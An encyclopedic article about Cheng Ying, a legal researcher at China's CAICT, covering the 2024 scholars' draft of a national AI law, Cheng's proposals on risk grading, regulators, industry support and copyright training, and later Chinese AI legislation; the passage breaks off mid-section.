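# Cheng Ying, AI law researcher at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology

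## Cheng Ying's post at CAICT and the record of their career

Cheng Ying (程莹) is a Chinese researcher in artificial intelligence law. In 2024, the only year for which a public record has been found, Cheng was a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院), a research body in Beijing that advises the Chinese government on technology policy. In March of that year, Cheng and six other experts published a proposal for a national AI law, known as the scholars' draft, which has no official status. Cheng was the only one of the seven who did not hold a university post.

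Outside China, Cheng is known, if at all, from that draft. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, published an English translation on 2 May 2024. The translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), opens with each drafter's name, title and employer, and lists Cheng third. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an English edition, also interviewed Cheng about the text. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor in Chongqing and a fellow drafter, credited the draft to "seven schools" in *人工智能法* ("The AI Law"; Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a group of short signed essays to which Cheng also contributed. CAICT is not a school, however, and most of what sets Cheng apart from the other six comes from the kind of institution it is.

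### CAICT and its ministry

CAICT describes itself in its 2020 *新基建产品手册* ("New Infrastructure Product Manual") as a research institution directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Chinese term for such a body, 事业单位, is usually translated "public institution" and covers state organisations that provide a service such as research, teaching or medicine and are neither government departments nor companies. CAICT can therefore advise on a regulation, draft a standard or test a product, but it cannot make law. The ministry can issue rules. It supervises the telecommunications, electronics and manufacturing industries and is also supposed to make them grow, and these two jobs sometimes conflict.

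CAICT says its work for the state covers strategy, planning, policy, standards, testing and certification, in fields that include 5G networks, cloud computing, blockchain, connected vehicles, AI and network security. It also lists working infrastructure, including a national platform that monitors security threats to the industrial internet (the networks that link factory equipment). This is much more than a think tank usually does. CAICT's researchers have colleagues who test the products, whereas a law professor who writes about the burdens of compliance knows them mostly from reading and interviews.

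The manual is a fair example of how CAICT works. In March 2020 the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for faster construction of 5G networks and data centres. By April CAICT had gathered its research and services under the new slogan and was offering them to local governments and industry. Its legal researchers probably work the same way, starting from a policy that others have chosen and studying how to carry it out.

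It is harder to trace how CAICT's research then reaches government. CAICT publishes some of it in white papers and reports. It also supports its ministry's planning and policy work directly, but this leaves few traces, and a reader of a finished regulation can seldom tell which sentence began in a CAICT memo. In July 2023, seven agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued interim rules for generative AI services. CAICT's ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, was one of them. Cheng therefore worked at an institution with a standing channel to one of the bodies that write China's AI rules, though this doesn't show that anything Cheng wrote reached an official.

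### The policy institute and the Internet Law Research Center

In the May 2024 essay in Yang and colleagues, Cheng's affiliation is CAICT's Policy and Economics Research Institute (政策与经济研究所). CAICT has a separate institute for AI. Broadly, the AI institute deals with the technology, including the testing and standardisation of AI systems, while the policy institute deals with regulation, law and the economics of the digital sector.

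CAICT also has an Internet Law Research Center, where Cheng's subject would fit very well. According to the bookseller Porchlight Books' page for *Caict*, the centre studies legal and policy questions about communications, the internet and big data, along with international rules and market opening under the World Trade Organization. It advises government departments on legislation and tries to connect officials with companies.

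By 2026 the centre was certainly working on AI. Its director, He Bo, discussed AI that August with the newspaper Time Weekly, in an interview by Yuan and Zhao (2026), *AI自作主张，未经授权行为频发！专访中国信通院何波* (roughly, "AI acts on its own: an interview with CAICT's He Bo"). Its topics included two that Cheng had taken up in 2024: AI companies' use of copyrighted works, and who should pay when an AI system does harm.

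No source found so far places Cheng at the centre. The essay's signature lists the policy institute but no smaller unit, and the draft and the newspaper interview give only CAICT. Cheng may still have been a member, since a researcher may sign with only the larger unit. Cheng and the centre share a subject and an employer, but that is weak evidence of membership, so the question remains open.

The interview with He Bo also gives some idea of how far one CAICT researcher's opinions can stand for the institution's. In 2024, Cheng wanted a new AI law to settle when developers may train on copyrighted works without permission. He Bo told Yuan and Zhao that the answer might eventually have to come through an amendment to the Copyright Law, and that the main task in AI governance was to carry out the rules already in force. These positions are more or less compatible, and two years of new regulation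 lie between them, but they differ enough that it would be rash to read Cheng's essay as CAICT policy. Cheng signed it as an individual, alongside academics who did the same.

### A law researcher with an engineer's title

Senior engineer (高级工程师) is a professional rank in China, and holding it does not imply that a person builds things. It belongs to a national system of technical titles (职称) that grades staff across the professions, with a separate ladder for each line of work. University teachers rise from lecturer to associate professor to professor, and staff of research academies from assistant to associate to full research fellow. The engineering ladder runs from assistant engineer to engineer to senior engineer, and then to a top grade usually translated as "professor-level" or "full senior" engineer. A senior engineer ranks at about the level of an associate professor. Cheng's rank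 was therefore comparable with that of three of the other drafters, who were associate professors, and a step below that of the remaining three, who were full professors.

Cheng writes about law but holds an engineering rank, most likely because of the employer. CAICT grew out of telecommunications research, and such an institution would naturally use engineering ranks for its staff. The titles listed in Yang and colleagues fit this explanation. Eight people wrote there about a single piece of legislation, and their titles tend to follow their institutions: the university teachers are professors or associate professors, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is an associate research fellow, and Cheng of CAICT is a senior engineer. The title is therefore not evidence of whether Cheng trained as an engineer. Nor does it show that the group recruited a technical expert to check the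 lawyers' work, though someone reading the list of drafters in translation could easily suppose so.

In China, a researcher's rank is separate from their position. Zhou Hui's signature gives both, the rank of associate research fellow and the position of deputy director of a research office, but Cheng's gives only the rank and the institute. It is therefore unknown whether Cheng led a team, worked alone, or had any managerial duties.

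### What the record contains

The dated record of Cheng's career covers less than three months. It begins on 16 March 2024, when the drafters presented their text in Beijing and a law institute at East China University of Political Science and Law posted it on its WeChat account. In the posted text, Zhang and colleagues list Cheng as a senior engineer at CAICT.

The interview with the Global Times followed within days, judging by the events it mentions, and the newspaper gave Cheng the same title. The drafters seem to have divided the subjects among themselves. Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University spoke about data, computing power and insurance, Xu Xiaoben of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law about foreign companies, and Cheng about the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament had adopted that week. Cheng compared the two texts and discussed the bargaining inside the EU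 and the effect of its rules on business elsewhere. This is the closest the record comes to showing a specialisation, but it is weak evidence because the division may only reflect the questions the newspaper asked.

The same report gives the only hint of Cheng's earlier work. The Global Times said it had "learnt" that all the drafters had experience of taking part in legislation. If that is right, Cheng had worked on some law or regulation before March 2024, as one might expect of a policy researcher at a ministry's institute. But the newspaper named no law, and "taking part" can mean anything from writing clauses to attending a consultation meeting. It also made the claim about the group as a whole, and it would have had reason to stress their experience, because the article presented the draft as a possible guide for future legislation.

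Cheng's own essay came two months later, in the May 2024 issue of Beihang University's social sciences journal, which had received the manuscript on 8 May. It fills a little less than two pages and is the only text found under Cheng's name alone. It is signed "senior engineer, Policy and Economics Research Institute, CAICT", the latest title found for Cheng. The essay shows traces of Cheng's work at CAICT. Cheng supports several points with survey findings (调研) about Chinese AI developers, or with what companies "generally report" about their dealings with regulators. None of the other essays printed with it relies on such evidence to the same degree, and a go-between for government and industry would have ready access to it. Cheng does not name the surveys or say who ran them or how many companies answered, so readers cannot check the findings or be sure that they were CAICT's.

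No source has turned up for Cheng's degrees, for any earlier or later post, or for any credited CAICT report or conference talk.

### Other people called Cheng Ying

Anyone trying to fill these gaps could easily mistake another person's career for Cheng's. Cheng is a common surname and Ying a common given name, and "Cheng Ying", written in Latin letters without tone marks, can stand for many combinations of Chinese characters.

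Cheng Ying is easy to confuse with a namesake in telecommunications. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has a profile page, ITU's *CHENG Ying*, for a senior engineer with more than seven years at China Unicom, a large state-owned telephone and internet operator. This Ying Cheng works on cloud computing and software-controlled networks, has helped to edit international technical standards, and has more than ten papers and two Chinese patents. The two records share a name and rank, and CAICT's parent ministry supervises the telecommunications industry. Combining them would explain why a law researcher has an engineering title, but such a convenient explanation calls for suspicion. Although people do move from operators to research institutes, nothing connects the China Unicom engineer with CAICT or with law, so the standards and patents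 should stay out of any account of the drafter.

The Chinese characters narrow the search but don't identify Cheng on their own, since many people write their name 程莹. Many scholars came to AI law from data protection or the regulation of algorithms, but a paper on either subject signed 程莹 could be attributed to Cheng only if the author's note named CAICT. No paper from before 2024 with such a note has turned up, so how Cheng came to work on AI law is unknown.

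## The 2024 scholars' draft of an AI law and Cheng's place among its drafters

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a legislative work plan for the year that included an AI law. It planned to prepare a draft for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which passes most national laws. Zheng Zhifeng, Cheng's fellow drafter, cited the plan in his May 2024 essay in Yang and colleagues and expected a single, comprehensive law soon. No such law emerged, and in the meantime legal scholars wrote their own drafts.

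The first was the Model AI Law, which a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released in August 2023 and had updated to version 2.0 by the following spring. Zhou Hui, who explained it in the same group of essays, pointed out that China already had rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. But these rules ranked low in the legal order, which limited their scope and means of enforcement, so Zhou wanted a statute to cover the field properly.

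The group that included Cheng published its draft on 16 March 2024. By then, according to the editors who introduced the essays, most academics in the field wanted faster AI legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and rules.

### The seven drafters

Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law is listed first among the drafters, followed by Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, Cheng of CAICT, Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University, Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law, Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Xiaoben of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law. They represent six universities and CAICT, rather than the "seven schools" Zheng mentions. Legal 500's guide for lawyers, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, credits the draft only to scholars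 at Zhang's university, leaving out CAICT.

No source found so far shows who wrote which part. Zhang and colleagues list the seven as a "Drafting Expert Group". The names are not listed by rank or alphabetically, since Zheng, a full professor, comes sixth and Cheng third. The order may reflect how much each person contributed, but nobody has confirmed this.

Cheng put their name to the whole draft, and there is no good reason to credit them with any particular article. In the essays of May 2024, Han argued for the same four exclusions from the law that the draft contains, and a note in Cheng's essay on training AI with copyrighted works closely follows the wording of the draft's Article 24. But the essays came after the draft, and a drafter may well explain or repeat a clause that a colleague wrote.

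### Developers, providers and users

The draft has 96 articles in nine chapters and leaves its starting date blank. Most of its duties depend on a person's or company's role. A developer makes an AI product or service, a provider offers it to others, and a user uses it. One company can have several roles. For example, a firm that trains a chatbot and runs it on its own website is both developer and provider.

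Developers must work to improve the quality of their training data. Providers must mark AI-generated content and explain to users what a product does, what its limits are and how to complain. Both must assess a product's risks before offering it, keep the assessment for at least three years, and report major safety incidents to the authorities. These duties also apply to activity abroad that may affect China's national security, its public interest or the rights of people in China.

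The drafters proposed that existing government departments each supervise AI in their own field, under a national coordination mechanism, with no new regulator. The Model AI Law instead provides for a single AI authority, which Zhou defended as a way to stop several agencies from regulating the same thing.

### Critical AI

Under Article 61, regulators would supervise AI "by grade and category" (分级分类), sorting systems by their importance to the economy and society and by the harm they could do, and supervising the higher grades more closely. The draft leaves the departments to write the scale of grades and revise it as the technology changes, which Zhang Linghan saw as protection against crude uniform rules. Zhou objected to such grading because companies can't plan around unclear standards, and the Model AI Law instead uses a negative list, a published list of activities that need a licence.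 Zhou's objection is partly justified for the scholars' draft, which describes only the top tier, critical AI (关键人工智能).

An AI system can be critical for any of four reasons:

- It runs in critical information infrastructure, meaning networks and systems that essential services depend on.
- It significantly affects a person's life, freedom, dignity or similar personal rights.
- It is a foundation model (a large general model on which others build products) that has reached "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and use.
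- Another law or regulation puts it in the category.

The drafters gave no figure for the third test. This was probably wise, since any number chosen in 2024 would have become outdated, but without one we can't tell which of today's models would qualify.

Regulators would identify critical AI and notify the provider, who would have seven working days to register on a national platform. Developers and providers of critical AI would also have to set up a safety management unit and publish the contact details of a responsible person. They would have to assess the system's risks at least once a year, warn users of any they find, keep an emergency plan, and report mergers and closures. The state would also carry out regular assessments and random inspections.

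Ordinary AI, which falls outside this category, still carries all the general duties, including a risk assessment before every launch. The category therefore gives those outside it only part of the relief that Zhang Linghan described. Fines apply to both kinds of AI. A company that breaks the law and refuses to correct itself could be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000 at the 2024 exchange rate). In serious cases the limit rises to 50 million yuan or five percent of the previous year's turnover.

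### Promotion, users' rights and special uses

The longest chapter, with 18 articles, is about promoting AI. It covers public computing power for small firms, access to government data, open-source projects, tax credits and training. In the English translation, 17 of the articles open with the words "The State", usually followed by a promise to support or encourage something. None of the 17 specifies a sum or a deadline, whereas the duties of companies come with both deadlines and fines. The remaining article, Article 24, is the most concrete rule in the chapter and lets developers train on copyrighted works under certain conditions.

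Under the draft's chapter on users' rights, people whose interests an AI system may significantly affect can ask the provider for an explanation, reject a decision that AI made alone, and have it made again with a human involved. If the provider refuses, they can sue. An employer may not punish or dismiss a worker solely on the basis of AI.

Another chapter has extra rules for nine uses, including news, face recognition and other biometrics, self-driving cars and social credit. Government bodies, courts and medical services may treat an AI decision only as a reference. Developers of general-purpose AI must use "value alignment" (getting a system to act in accordance with human values) and report the results of their safety assessments.

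### What the draft leaves out

Article 95 excludes personal and family use, scientific research, and free and open-source AI. It leaves military AI to separate rules. Han argued that university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments for pure research, and that people who give away a model can't really control what others build with it.

The open-source exclusion is the hardest to defend as written. In July 2026 Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had released open-source models with on the order of a trillion parameters. The technology site IThome (2026) reported the remarks in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* ("Planning agency to speed up the AI Law"). Read literally, Article 95 would exempt such models from the whole law if they were free of charge, including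 from the duties for critical AI that their size might otherwise bring. The drafters may not have intended this, because Article 90 separately relieves open-source foundation models of one kind of liability, which would be largely pointless if the law did not apply to them.

The draft also allows a reduced penalty, or none, for a company that has a working compliance system and cooperates with investigators. This leniency can extend to criminal penalties if the company admits guilt. Companies that join a supervised pilot, or regulatory sandbox, may get easier entry conditions and some relief from liability.

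### An example: AI in a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a system that looks for tumours in lung scans. A medical software company built it on a foundation model from a large AI firm, which charges for access.

The AI firm is the developer and provider of the foundation model. It must work to improve its training data, assess the model's risks, and sign a contract with the software company on permitted uses, restrictions, risk handling and legal liability. If regulators decide that the model is large enough and widely enough used, the firm also has the duties for critical AI.

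As the developer and provider of the finished system, the software company must make its own risk assessment and tell the hospital what the system can and cannot do. Because a missed tumour can be fatal, regulators would very likely class the system as critical, whatever the size of the company or the underlying model. The company would then have to register it, assess it every year, and design it so that doctors can supervise it effectively.

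The hospital is a user and has far fewer duties. It needs the proper medical licences, and its doctors must make the diagnosis themselves, using the system's output as a reference. As a user of critical AI, it must also give priority to secure products when buying equipment and services. But if the hospital offered the system directly to patients through its own app, it would arguably become a provider too.

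When a doctor operates the system, the patient is not a user but can still ask for an explanation as a person whose interests the system affects. The request goes to the provider, here a software company the patient has probably never heard of. If the system misses a tumour and the patient is harmed, the company must compensate the patient unless it can prove it was not at fault. The hospital is liable for its own mistakes.

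If the foundation model is free and open-source, however, the AI firm owes nothing under a literal reading of the draft, not even the contract, and the software company has to deal with any weakness in the model on its own.

### China's AI legislation since the draft

English-language descriptions can make the scholars' draft look like a government bill. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology called its translation "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law". AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, correctly lists *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) as not enacted, but attributes the proposal to "an authority". The drafters had no authority to propose a law. According to Legal 500, the government has not published an official draft, although AI legislation was in the NPC's work plans for 2025 and 2026.

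The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee's plans for 2026 came out on 11 May. Legal Daily (2026), a newspaper that covers the legal system, quoted both in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (roughly, "Give priority to encouraging innovation and supporting development"). The State Council planned to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The NPC Standing Committee listed the subject among projects that the relevant bodies should research and draft, with deliberation to follow if circumstances allowed. This is a fairly weak commitment, since it sets no date and the State Council had already planned to prepare an AI law three years earlier.

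The planning agency has sounded more eager. After its press conference of 31 July, Securities Times (2026) ran the headline *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* ("Planning agency: work on the AI law will speed up"). IThome ran almost the same headline, but the remarks it reported were about monitoring risks and dealing with AI's effects on the economy and jobs, so the spokesman's exact promise is unclear. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the agency, said that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's report of her remarks, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation", 2026), added that the country still had no unified national AI law and linked to an October report on another academic proposal, from Zhejiang University.

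The NPC Standing Committee was in session that week. Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) names the bills under discussion on 4 November, and none is an AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that two days later the committee passed laws on subjects ranging from cross-border corruption to Antarctica. Its one decision on AI was to ratify an agreement setting up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. No later official step towards a national AI law has turned up.

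Some Chinese scholars think the delay is sensible. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily that China should first make narrower rules for particular fields and write a unified law when conditions are ripe. Zhi argued that AI is used in such different ways that a general law written too early could end up as a set of empty principles. The drafters had tried to address this problem with their chapter on special uses, but many of its articles are only a sentence or two long. The article on medical AI, for instance, contains two rules for hospitals and no guidance on how to test a diagnostic system.

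Some of the draft's proposals have since become binding through other rules. The draft would have required providers to put hidden markers in AI-generated content, and visible ones where the public might be misled. Separate national measures have required both kinds of label since September 2025, according to Legal 500. Rules from 2023 already required providers to identify synthetic content, so the later measures are not evidence that the drafters influenced the government. The draft's proposals for critical AI, which included yearly assessments, registration and inspections, have had less success. Their nearest counterpart is perhaps the much narrower ethics review in force since March 2026, which may require outside experts to examine certain high-risk projects.

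## What kind of AI law Cheng argued for

Cheng's own views are in the May 2024 essay 论人工智能法的立法定位 ("On the Legislative Positioning of the AI Law"), on pages 168 and 169 of the Beihang journal. It appeared in the joint feature by Yang and colleagues, directly after Zhou Hui's defence of the Model AI Law. Cheng used "positioning" to mean the place an AI law should take among China's other laws and the job it should do there. Cheng discussed this in the first half of the essay and made six more specific proposals in the second. Two of them, on the law's scope and its regulators, also concern positioning.

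In the essay, Cheng doesn't mention the scholars' draft or use its term "critical AI", although Zhang Linghan and Zheng Zhifeng both discuss the draft by name in the same feature. The essay is therefore the better guide to Cheng's opinion where it differs from the draft. No later statement by Cheng on the subject has been found, so it is unknown whether Cheng still holds these views.

### Four relationships

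Cheng wanted a basic law for the whole field and named four relationships that lawmakers would have to settle.

A promotion law (促进法) commits the state to supporting an activity, while a management law (管理法) imposes duties on those who carry it out. Cheng wanted a single statute to do both. It would support research, training, data and computing power, and set out companies' duties and regulators' responsibilities. Regulators would cooperate with companies, supervise them throughout development, and treat them leniently after a breach if they complied.

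Hardly anyone in the debate rejects this balance. The planning agency's spokesman called in July 2026 for a "dynamic balance" between development and security, according to a summary on the news site TMTPost. Agreeing on balance settles little, because the main disagreements are over duties that protect the public at a company's expense. Cheng fairly clearly sympathizes with companies there, since five of the six proposals would support them or lighten their legal burden.

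Cheng advised that the AI law should state principles and leave the detail to separate laws for particular industries, following an old maxim of Chinese lawmaking, 宜粗不宜细 ("better coarse than fine"). Regulatory sandboxes could provide the trial experience for writing those sectoral laws. Cheng recommended that they set the conditions for testing self-driving cars on roads and the division of liability when medical AI causes harm.

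Cheng didn't explain this choice at length, but Zheng gave a good reason for it in the next essay. Self-driving cars mainly raise questions about accidents, face recognition about data, and generative AI about copyright, so one set of rules is unlikely to suit all three. Zheng nevertheless wanted the AI law to have a chapter on typical uses, with clauses that defer to other laws where they exist. The scholars' draft, which Cheng had signed two months before publishing the essay, follows Zheng's plan, so the essay is slightly at odds with it. However, the draft's articles on such uses are short enough to leave most of the detail to later laws.

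Cheng's third concern was how new rules would fit with existing ones. The Civil Code, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law already contained preliminary rules on deepfakes and face recognition. Companies told researchers that some of the reviews they faced overlapped. Cheng wanted the AI law to connect with the older rules, set up a unified system of assessment and review, and make clear which regulators were responsible.

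The last relationship, between domestic law and international governance, is the least developed. Cheng wanted a flexible law that took account of international rules and gave China legal support in helping to shape them, but proposed no particular clause. China has since taken part in international AI governance without such a law. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, a survey of Chinese AI regulation by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, cites a 2024 United Nations resolution on building AI capacity that China sponsored and more than 140 countries endorsed. Xinhua also reported that the legislature ratified the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization in November 2026. An AI law might still help China carry out what it agrees abroad.

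### Risk grades or a negative list

Cheng thought that China was ahead of the other countries trying to catch up in AI, and that regulating every AI system alike would slow China down. Cheng wanted the law to identify the areas that need close supervision and relax the rules elsewhere. To separate these areas, lawmakers would consider a system's use, technical capability and number of users, and then define categories such as "high-risk AI" and "foundation models".

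These criteria can cover different kinds of systems. A simple program that helps diagnose patients might qualify because of its use, and a general chatbot because of its capability or its many users. Cheng didn't say how to weigh one criterion against another, or how many users would be enough.

Cheng relied on two foreign precedents. Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, though the Act separately addresses general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". US President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required disclosure only for models more capable than GPT-4, by Cheng's account, and left models already on the market largely alone.

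Zhou argued that unclear grades make it hard for companies to plan and raise their compliance costs. Under the Model AI Law, only activities on the negative list would need a permit. Providers of anything else would just have to file a record with the authorities once they had enough users. Companies that did only research and development off the list would not have to file. In principle, a start-up could tell whether it needed a permit or had to file by reading the list and counting its users.

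This is an advantage, but the AI authority would still have to write the list. Under *Model Law v. 1.0* (DigiChina, 2023), an English translation of the first version, it would do so by considering AI's importance to the economy and society and the harm it might cause. Under the scholars' draft, regulators must consider almost the same things when they set grades. Zhou's system therefore requires the same difficult judgment as Cheng's, but officials must make it in advance and publish the result. This helps a company that is launching a product now, but gives less protection to one planning a product for two years' time, because the authority can revise the list.

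Permits can also slow developers down. In version 1.0, the authority has up to 45 days to decide on a complete application and can take ten more. The permit holder must apply again if the system's risks change because of technical improvements or changes in who uses it and how. A developer that releases a new model every few months could have to apply almost continuously.

The scholars' draft avoids the queue because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a company can develop its system first and takes on the stricter duties only once regulators have designated it as critical. However, the company may learn of those duties only after it has invested in the product, which was Zhou's concern.

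A law that grades AI by risk could answer much of this objection by publishing its thresholds. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Cheng cited the Act but asked only that China define its categories "scientifically". Zhou's criticism therefore holds for the essay as written, but not for risk grades in general.

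Neither Cheng nor Zhou offered data on how companies respond to grades or lists. The foreign precedents also support Cheng's argument less than they once did. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (roughly, "Rebuilding AI legislation around trust"), notes the criticism that the EU's strict grading has made it harder for small and medium-sized companies to enter the market. Cheng had expected grading to lighten their burden. Wang Yi still recommends a graded AI law for China, so the criticism is perhaps a warning about how strict the grades should be.

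### A basic law or sectoral laws first

Cheng argued that the basic law should come first and guide the sectoral laws. Zhi Zhenfeng defended the opposite order in the July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. Zhi cited the danger of empty principles and pointed out that China's short, narrow rules had dealt with concrete problems such as the misuse of face recognition. Court cases and local laws would meanwhile provide experience for a national statute. Zhi thought lawmakers should wait to pass that statute until they understood how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how well the existing rules work.

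There is a good case for Cheng's order too. Ministries that legislate separately can repeat or contradict one another, and some problems arise in every industry. A chatbot, a diagnostic system and a translation service all need training data, and each raises the question of whether the model's developer or the company that built on it should pay for harm. A law limited to principles is also less likely to go out of date. According to a commentary published by Fudan University, a hurried law may fail to keep pace with AI. That risk is greater for detailed technical rules than for the coarse provisions Cheng recommended.

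A coarser law, though, comes closer to the empty principles that Zhi feared. Cheng's essay partly addresses this problem, because it recommends fairly definite provisions on training data and liability. The most sensible reading is that Cheng wanted the AI law to be precise about problems common to all industries and brief about those that one industry can settle for itself.

On this reading, Zhi's position is fairly close to Cheng's. Zhi also wanted lawmakers to fill the gaps on data, intellectual property and liability, and to move the rules on algorithm filing and safety assessment into higher-ranking law. They disagree mainly about whether to do this in one statute now. Dai Xin of Peking University, whom Legal Daily interviewed alongside Zhi, suggested that a general law could usefully name the values that the whole industry must take seriously and specify who decides which questions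 and by what procedure, which even a short law could do.

Self-driving cars are the best test so far of Cheng's and Zhi's views. Wang and colleagues trace the regulation of these cars from Beijing's road-test rules of December 2017 to national test rules in 2018, a Shenzhen ordinance in 2022 and a national pilot for more highly automated cars in November 2023. In August 2026 the NPC Standing Committee reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions* (2026). Cheng was right about where these rules belonged. But local and national authorities developed them without a basic AI law, which supports Zhi's view of the order.

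Finance is a less successful example of sectoral regulation. Low barriers to entry helped automated investment advice spread quickly in China, but by mid-2022 many banks had stopped offering it. Wang and colleagues attribute the industry's troubles to limited oversight. Sectoral regulation works only if the sector's regulator acts in time, and a basic law could at least set minimum duties until it does.

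The evidence on local laws, which Zhi hoped would serve as experiments, is mixed. *瞭望* (Outlook), a Chinese news weekly, described them in *AI立法地方探路* ("Local governments explore AI legislation", 2026) as useful trials that prepare the way for national safety rules. Wang and colleagues studied an earlier group of these laws and found that they mostly repeated existing provisions and promoted local industry. National lawmakers can learn very little from such laws about which duties work.

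The government has not really chosen between the two approaches. Zhi noted that the State Council's 2026 plan calls for both comprehensive legislation and faster lawmaking on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Scholars are also divided, even within the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Institute of Law, where Zhou and Wang Yi support a dedicated AI law while Zhi would wait. In December 2025, Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice president of China University of Political Science and Law, publicly called for progress on AI legislation, as MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reports.

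CAICT's Internet Law Research Center was more guarded that month, advising lawmakers in *互联网法治研究报告* ("Research Report on Internet Rule of Law", 2025) to manage the "rhythm and progress" of internet legislation. This advice is compatible with either order, so it doesn't show that Cheng's employer supported a basic law.

### One authority or a coordinating body

Cheng's last proposal was that the AI law should leave room for new institutions and for reforms to the bodies that coordinate AI's development and supervision. Cheng cited a British government white paper, which argued that general-purpose models affect too many fields for any one regulator to cover and that central government should therefore coordinate. Cheng also cited the European AI Office, Spain's AI supervisory agency and the White House AI Council. These bodies have different roles. Spain's agency is a regulator, for instance,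 while the White House council coordinated the work of other departments. Cheng did not say which model China should follow.

Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law is much more definite. It makes a National AI Office responsible for AI, with other departments cooperating within their own responsibilities. The office would write the negative list and issue the permits. Zhou used the Chinese idiom "nine dragons managing the waters" (九龙治水) for the overlap between agencies that this should prevent.

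Cheng's essay contains evidence that this was already happening. Companies "generally" reported struggling to understand how the assessment of large models related to ethics review, and said the two partly overlapped. Providers of certain generative AI services must register with the internet regulator before launch, while separate measures govern ethics review in science and technology. A company might therefore have to explain the same risk, such as biased answers, to two sets of reviewers. Cheng gave no figures and did not identify the companies, so the extent of the problem is unclear. Legal scholar Wang Yi also judged that China's scattered AI rules contained duplication and gaps, but that assessment doesn't show how many companies are affected.

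If the companies were right, their complaint supports Zhou's position at least as well as Cheng's, because the most direct remedy for two overlapping reviews is to put one body in charge of both. Cheng came close to saying this when asking for a unified assessment system and clearly identified regulators, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the institutions undecided. Cheng may have meant that the law should assign the reviews now and leave the question of a top-level body for later, but does not say so explicitly in the essay.

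A single authority would not remove every overlap either. Health officials would still have to assess medical systems, and transport officials would have to assess self-driving cars, because an AI office would lack their expertise. Version 1.0 allows for this by keeping the other departments involved. It also makes the National AI Office responsible for both developing and managing AI, so the office would face the same conflict between growth and control as CAICT's own ministry. These are stronger grounds for Cheng's caution than the foreign examples, several of which were new bodies with little track record.

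China has since expanded its separate system for ethics review. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, describes three levels: ethics committees inside organisations, outside service centres, and expert reviews led by the government. A pilot programme is to begin in provincial-level regions that have national AI pilot zones, according to an interview in China Daily (2026). The service centres may help companies that lack the staff to do their own reviews. But companies could keep doing some of the same work twice unless regulators link these reviews to the assessment of large models.

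## What Cheng proposed for AI companies: funding, training data, liability and small firms

Cheng's proposals for AI companies, made in Yang and colleagues, rest on the premise that China is still catching up. In the same feature, Zhang Linghan described China in almost the same words and also wanted the law to lighten companies' duties. If the premise is right, cheaper data and lower legal risk for AI companies may benefit the whole country. But much of the burden would fall on authors, whose work would supply the data, and on injured people, who would have less recourse. Cheng wrote very little about either group.

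### Public money, tax relief and talent

Cheng thought Chinese AI lacked original theory, had weak points in its supply chains and faced continuing pressure from the United States. In the essay, Cheng proposed public research funding for basic AI technology and for key hardware and software. The state would also use industrial, financial and procurement policy to steer private investment towards the same areas, and would support science funds that are financed by donations and invest in AI.

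The tax proposals are more specific. Companies that run key projects would get tax relief, and venture capital firms might get it on their gains from AI. Cheng also wanted a higher "additional deduction" (加计扣除) for AI research, but didn't specify a rate. This deduction lets a company subtract more from its taxable income than it spent. Most Chinese companies have been able to claim an additional 100 percent since 2023, so research costing 1 million yuan reduces taxable income by 2 million. At the standard tax rate of 25 percent, the company saves 500,000 yuan in tax instead of 250,000.

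For talent, Cheng suggested new ways to evaluate researchers, manage projects and reward people who turn research into products. Article 30 of the scholars' draft by Zhang and colleagues lists the same measures. Article 29 adds research funding, tax credits for key projects and priority for safe and reliable AI in government procurement, but does not cover the additional deduction or venture capital.

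Neither text includes a method for choosing the "key" projects or an estimate of what the support would cost. In the same feature, Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue, a postdoctoral researcher in computer science, argued that markets should lead and the state should step in where they fail, as they do with basic algorithm research. Public money for basic research easily meets this test, but tax relief for an AI company meets it only if the company would otherwise have invested too little.

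### Training on copyrighted works

Cheng's case for loosening copyright relies on survey findings that Chinese developers trained large models mostly on foreign open-source data sets, and that the data they collected in China came mainly from local government portals and major news sites. Cheng largely blamed intellectual property rules for the lack of commercial data and of material from CNKI, China's main database of academic papers.

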